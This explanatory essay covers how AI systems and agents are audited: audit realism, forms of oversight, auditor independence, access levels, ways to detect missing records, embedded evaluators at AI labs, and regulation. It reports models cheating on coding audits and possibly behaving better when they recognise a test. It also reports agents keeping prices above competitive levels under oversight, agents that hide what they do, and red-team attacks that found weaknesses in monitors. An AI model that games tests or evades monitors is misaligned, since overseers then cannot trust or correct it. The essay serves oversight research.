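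Researchers have also tried making audits harder to recognise. If models behave well only because they spot a test, a more realistic test should reveal more cheating. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to build its scenarios from. This raised the auditor's average realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often the models cheated. A later study, *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), found that such resources had no consistent effect across its conditions. Results varied widely between pairings of auditor and model, and more realism may even have been associated with less of the behaviour the auditors were looking for.

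The effect of oversight also depends on its form and on the model. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared three forms of oversight for AI agents that set prices in a simulated two-firm market: logging the agents' decisions, asking an agent to revise a price, and vetoing the price. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, while a request to revise worked best on DeepSeek-Chat V3. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above the competitive level under all three. An audit regime that deters one model may therefore fail when the operator switches to another, even if the rules and penalties stay the same.

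## Who can act as auditor, with what access, and who keeps the auditor honest?

The calculations about fines and audit rates assume that an auditor who finds a violation reports it. But an auditor may hope for another contract from the firm under audit, or may see only the records that the firm chooses to show.

### Testing records or watching events

Some auditors test records that other people wrote, and others observe events themselves. "Third-party audit" usually means testing records. Financial auditors mostly compare invoices, ledgers and bank statements long after the sales, though they also visit warehouses to watch companies count their stock. In the cancelled-order dispute, someone who compares the two firms' logs a week later is testing records, while an arbitrator who takes the notary's place in the live web session is observing the cancellation.

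An auditor who only tests records, however skilled or honest, faces the limits Zhao proved. An observer avoids those limits only for the events they attended.

Outside reviews of AI companies can rely on even less direct evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's account of the risks of its own models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could find faults in its reasoning but could not check the facts behind it.

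Stress tests of monitoring systems are closer to direct observation. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own agents for misbehaviour, and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had earlier done the same at Anthropic. Testers know what happened because they caused it, so they can compare it with what the monitor recorded, but they learn much less about what agents did when nobody was testing.

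### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Some of the best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from a two-year field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Certain industrial plants in the state had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report the readings to the state regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee.

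For about half of 473 plants, the experiment changed these terms:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A common pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Technical staff returned to a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old terms, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors working under the new terms were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Plants audited under the new terms also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

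The experiment introduced most of the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. It does show that auditors with the same training and instruments gave much more accurate reports when their clients no longer chose or paid them.

Both of those changes could carry over to AI. Becker's condition for deterring crime also applies to auditors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a favourable report brings an auditor 40,000 dollars in repeat business, and that being caught giving a false one loses the auditor 300,000 dollars of future work. Re-checking one report in five is then enough to deter false reports, provided that re-checking a false report always exposes it. Assigning auditors at random removes most of the temptation to give false reports, because a company that can't choose its next auditor can't reward the last one with repeat business.

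Re-checking is harder to transfer to AI agents. A chimney that emits too much dust on Tuesday will probably emit too much on Friday, so a second visit tests the first reading. An agent sends a particular cancellation only once, and re-running its model may not reproduce it. A second auditor can re-read the same transcripts, which would expose a first auditor who ignored what was in them but would not show whether the transcripts were false or incomplete.

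Gujarat also had a legal limit on pollution and an accepted way to measure it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature because they rarely make structured claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. If a company reports good scores on tests of good behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the model to do well on those tests.

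This is less of a problem in a commercial dispute. A claim such as "The seller received a cancellation before 14:10" is about as definite as a dust reading, and two auditors with the same evidence should usually agree on it.

### From queries to infrastructure

The influential paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send a model queries and read the replies. White-box access adds the model's internal workings, including its weights, so auditors can mount stronger attacks, study how the model reaches an answer, and train it further to see what it can be made to do. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

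For agents, it helps to separate transcripts and infrastructure from the rest:

| Access | What an auditor can test | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the model responds to chosen tasks | What it did during training or real use |
| Transcripts | What the agents did in the runs supplied | Other runs, and entries that were false from the start |
| Model internals | How the model reaches its answers, and whether it recognises a test | What the harness did with the model's output |
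| Infrastructure | Whether every run leaves a log, who can edit it, and which runs the monitors cover | Events on other firms' computers |

An auditor who can only query a model usually sees the finished version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late and too narrow. First, a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Third, a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Apollo tests models for AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the attack on Hugging Face supports the first two reasons, since most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI had not released.

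METR has called for similar access after serious incidents. It wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Experts who can rerun a model can test whether small changes to the instructions make the behaviour more or less common, which they can't do with a transcript of one run.

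A dispute does not always require more access to the model. In the cancelled-order dispute, read-only access to both firms' network gateways for one hour would be more useful than access to the buyer's model, and much less intrusive.

Companies also have good reason to worry that an auditor will leak what it sees. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and had later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An auditor that holds several AI companies' secrets is an attractive target, so it may be safer for the auditor to work on each company's premises and equipment. But the company can then see what the auditor looks at, which could help it prepare its answers.

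### How an auditor can tell that something is missing

A company can mislead an honest auditor by leaving out the worst records. The investigators of the July attack noticed a gap in the records because they could compare messages on the agents' board with the transcripts they had received. If the agents leave no such board, an auditor needs another list of the records that should exist.

Bills for computing time could provide a list of runs to check against, since every run uses some. A cloud supplier's records might show 40,000 runs in a month for which the company has supplied only 36,000 transcripts. A better list would be an index held by an outsider, in which the company registers each run as it begins, before anybody knows which runs will be embarrassing. The auditor picks entries at random and asks for their transcripts. If the company has withheld 1% of the transcripts, a sample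 of 300 entries has about a 95% chance of including at least one that is missing. Sampling can't detect runs that the company never registered.

Two separate searches for the same incidents can also be used to estimate roughly how many both missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's monitors find 60 incidents, its employees report 40, and 24 appear on both lists. The monitors found 24 of the employees' 40, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all incidents, there were about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 76, so about 24 were missed by both. This method, which biologists use to count fish, gives too low a figure if some incidents are easy for everyone to spot and others are hard, which seems likely with agents that hide what they do.

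An auditor can also plant incidents to estimate how many real ones the monitors miss. If the auditor makes agents misbehave in 50 runs and the monitors flag 35, the monitors catch about 70% of such cases. A company with 70 recorded incidents may then have had about 100. With only 50 planted runs, the uncertainty in the catch rate alone makes any total from about 85 to 126 plausible. The estimate also depends on whether planted cases are as hard to detect as real ones.

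METR's proposal for "control assessments", published on 14 October 2026, pairs a survey of the misbehaviour on record with a test of whether that record understates the risk, and includes a pilot with Anthropic. A survey alone could reward a company for having poor monitors, because a company that detects less misbehaviour has less to report. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to an assessment of its monitors that refers to the same proposal.

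### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

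Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the laboratory it assesses. Accenture would not meet that standard, and its position resembles that of the Gujarat auditors before the experiment, who were paid by the companies they audited.

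Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) puts the team at six people and describes three levels of evaluator, with only METR at the highest. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information than METR but can also publish without permission.

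OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms vary a good deal:

| Evaluator | Access | What the company can keep out of the published report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company computers, offices and internal tools, on a par with Anthropic's own risk staff, but no customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance; Anthropic cannot veto publication |
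| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Anything, since Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and conversations with researchers | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach, in which the developer states a safety claim and the evaluator tries to confirm or refute it. This partly answers Cotra's complaint, although confirming that models have not tried to work against their developers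 requires a complete record.

Apollo says, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that under OpenAI's terms it can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report this and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Readers could then treat a refusal as a warning, unless OpenAI refuses so often that a refusal means little.

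METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards. METR chooses what to search for within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge, because each group gets only the access that OpenAI considers necessary for a particular assessment. His article also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

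Reports under older terms are still appearing. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues came out on 20 October, five days after Anthropic's announcement, but they had agreed to it earlier and did not have the new access. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part. The reviewers state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Readers have to check each report's terms, since the same evaluator may have very different rights in two reports published in the same month.

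### Does getting closer make an auditor less independent?

The main argument for embedding evaluators is that outsiders don't know what to ask for. An employee can hear from a colleague that one group of runs bypasses the monitors, while an outside auditor might never request the records that would show it. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Evaluators who stay for months can also watch people make decisions instead of relying on an account written afterwards.

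Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and could have any authority it has withdrawn by Anthropic. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. An accountant would generally have to withdraw from auditing someone they had lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR's staff would often fail a comparable test.

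METR looks much more financially independent than the auditors in Gujarat were. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so losing Anthropic's goodwill would not bankrupt it.

Losing access could still end much of METR's work. Its list of risk assessments and model evaluations has 22 entries, 19 of them marked as partnerships with companies. The other three concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that release many of their models for anyone to download. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to see anything has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if it isn't paid. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged a similar pressure when writing about OpenAI.

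Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't remove them for writing an unwelcome report. Anthropic's agreement lets METR publish freely but doesn't give it that kind of authority. A company could make its promise more credible by agreeing to a fixed term and letting the evaluator announce if its access ends early.

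The company's employees also need to feel safe talking to the evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. On-site evaluators learn much less from employees who fear for their jobs.

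Confidentiality is another problem, because under Anthropic's scheme evaluators publish reasoned conclusions based on evidence the public can't see. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on judgements they can't inspect, and embedding an evaluator partly replaces the company's private judgement with someone else's. Apollo and METR can at least explain how redactions affect their findings. METR may also say whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, without revealing their contents.

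A close relationship between auditor and company seems worthwhile for questions that outsiders could not investigate, such as what happens during training. Its drawbacks shrink if a second evaluator, chosen by someone else, re-checks some of the work. Companies will also sometimes accept weaker control over publication. The pilot agreements for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave participants no right to approve the industry-wide report.

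### What the rules require

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to Formosa Deportiva, it is still unclear who will fund the evaluators, what they will be able to see and whom they will report to. A company that signed the accord can choose and pay its own auditor, the same arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat.

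The EU AI Act gives a public authority more power. Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) if the documents it has requested are insufficient or if it is investigating a Europe-wide risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, so the provider doesn't choose them and they don't depend on it for their next job. The Commission can also request access to the model, including its source code. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

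The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would require people who carry out AI audits under state law to enrol with a state agency, and would let the public report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment could help expose an auditor who repeatedly signs false reports, but the bill leaves the question of who needs an audit to other laws.

| Rule | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor may see | Evidence for an agent's counterparty |
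|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Not settled | Not settled | No enforceable right |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | Presumably the Commission, for the experts it appoints | The model, by technical means that can include source code | No right to the findings or the logs |
| AB 1405, 2025 text | Depends on the law that requires the audit | Depends on that law | Depends on that law | No right to the logs |

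None of these rules was written for a dispute between two firms. Article 85 of the EU Act lets anyone complain to a regulator about a suspected breach, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions that affect them. Neither would give the seller in the cancelled-order dispute a copy of the buyer's log. The EU's powers over general-purpose models apply to the company that supplies the model, but the firms that run the agents hold the evidence about the cancellation.

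The seller's best legal route to that evidence is probably a lawsuit, because many courts can order the other side to hand over documents. But for a $12,000 order, lawyers could easily cost more than the goods.

A contractual right to an audit would be cheaper. A marketplace could keep a list of auditors, draw one at random for each dispute, and give that auditor read-only access to both firms' gateways for the hour in question. If 10,000 orders a month led to 50 disputes and each audit cost 1,000 dollars, a fee of 5 dollars on every order would cover the cost. Neither the buyer nor the seller would choose the auditor or pay the bill directly. The marketplace would have to be neutral, and someone else would need to re-check some of its auditors' reports.
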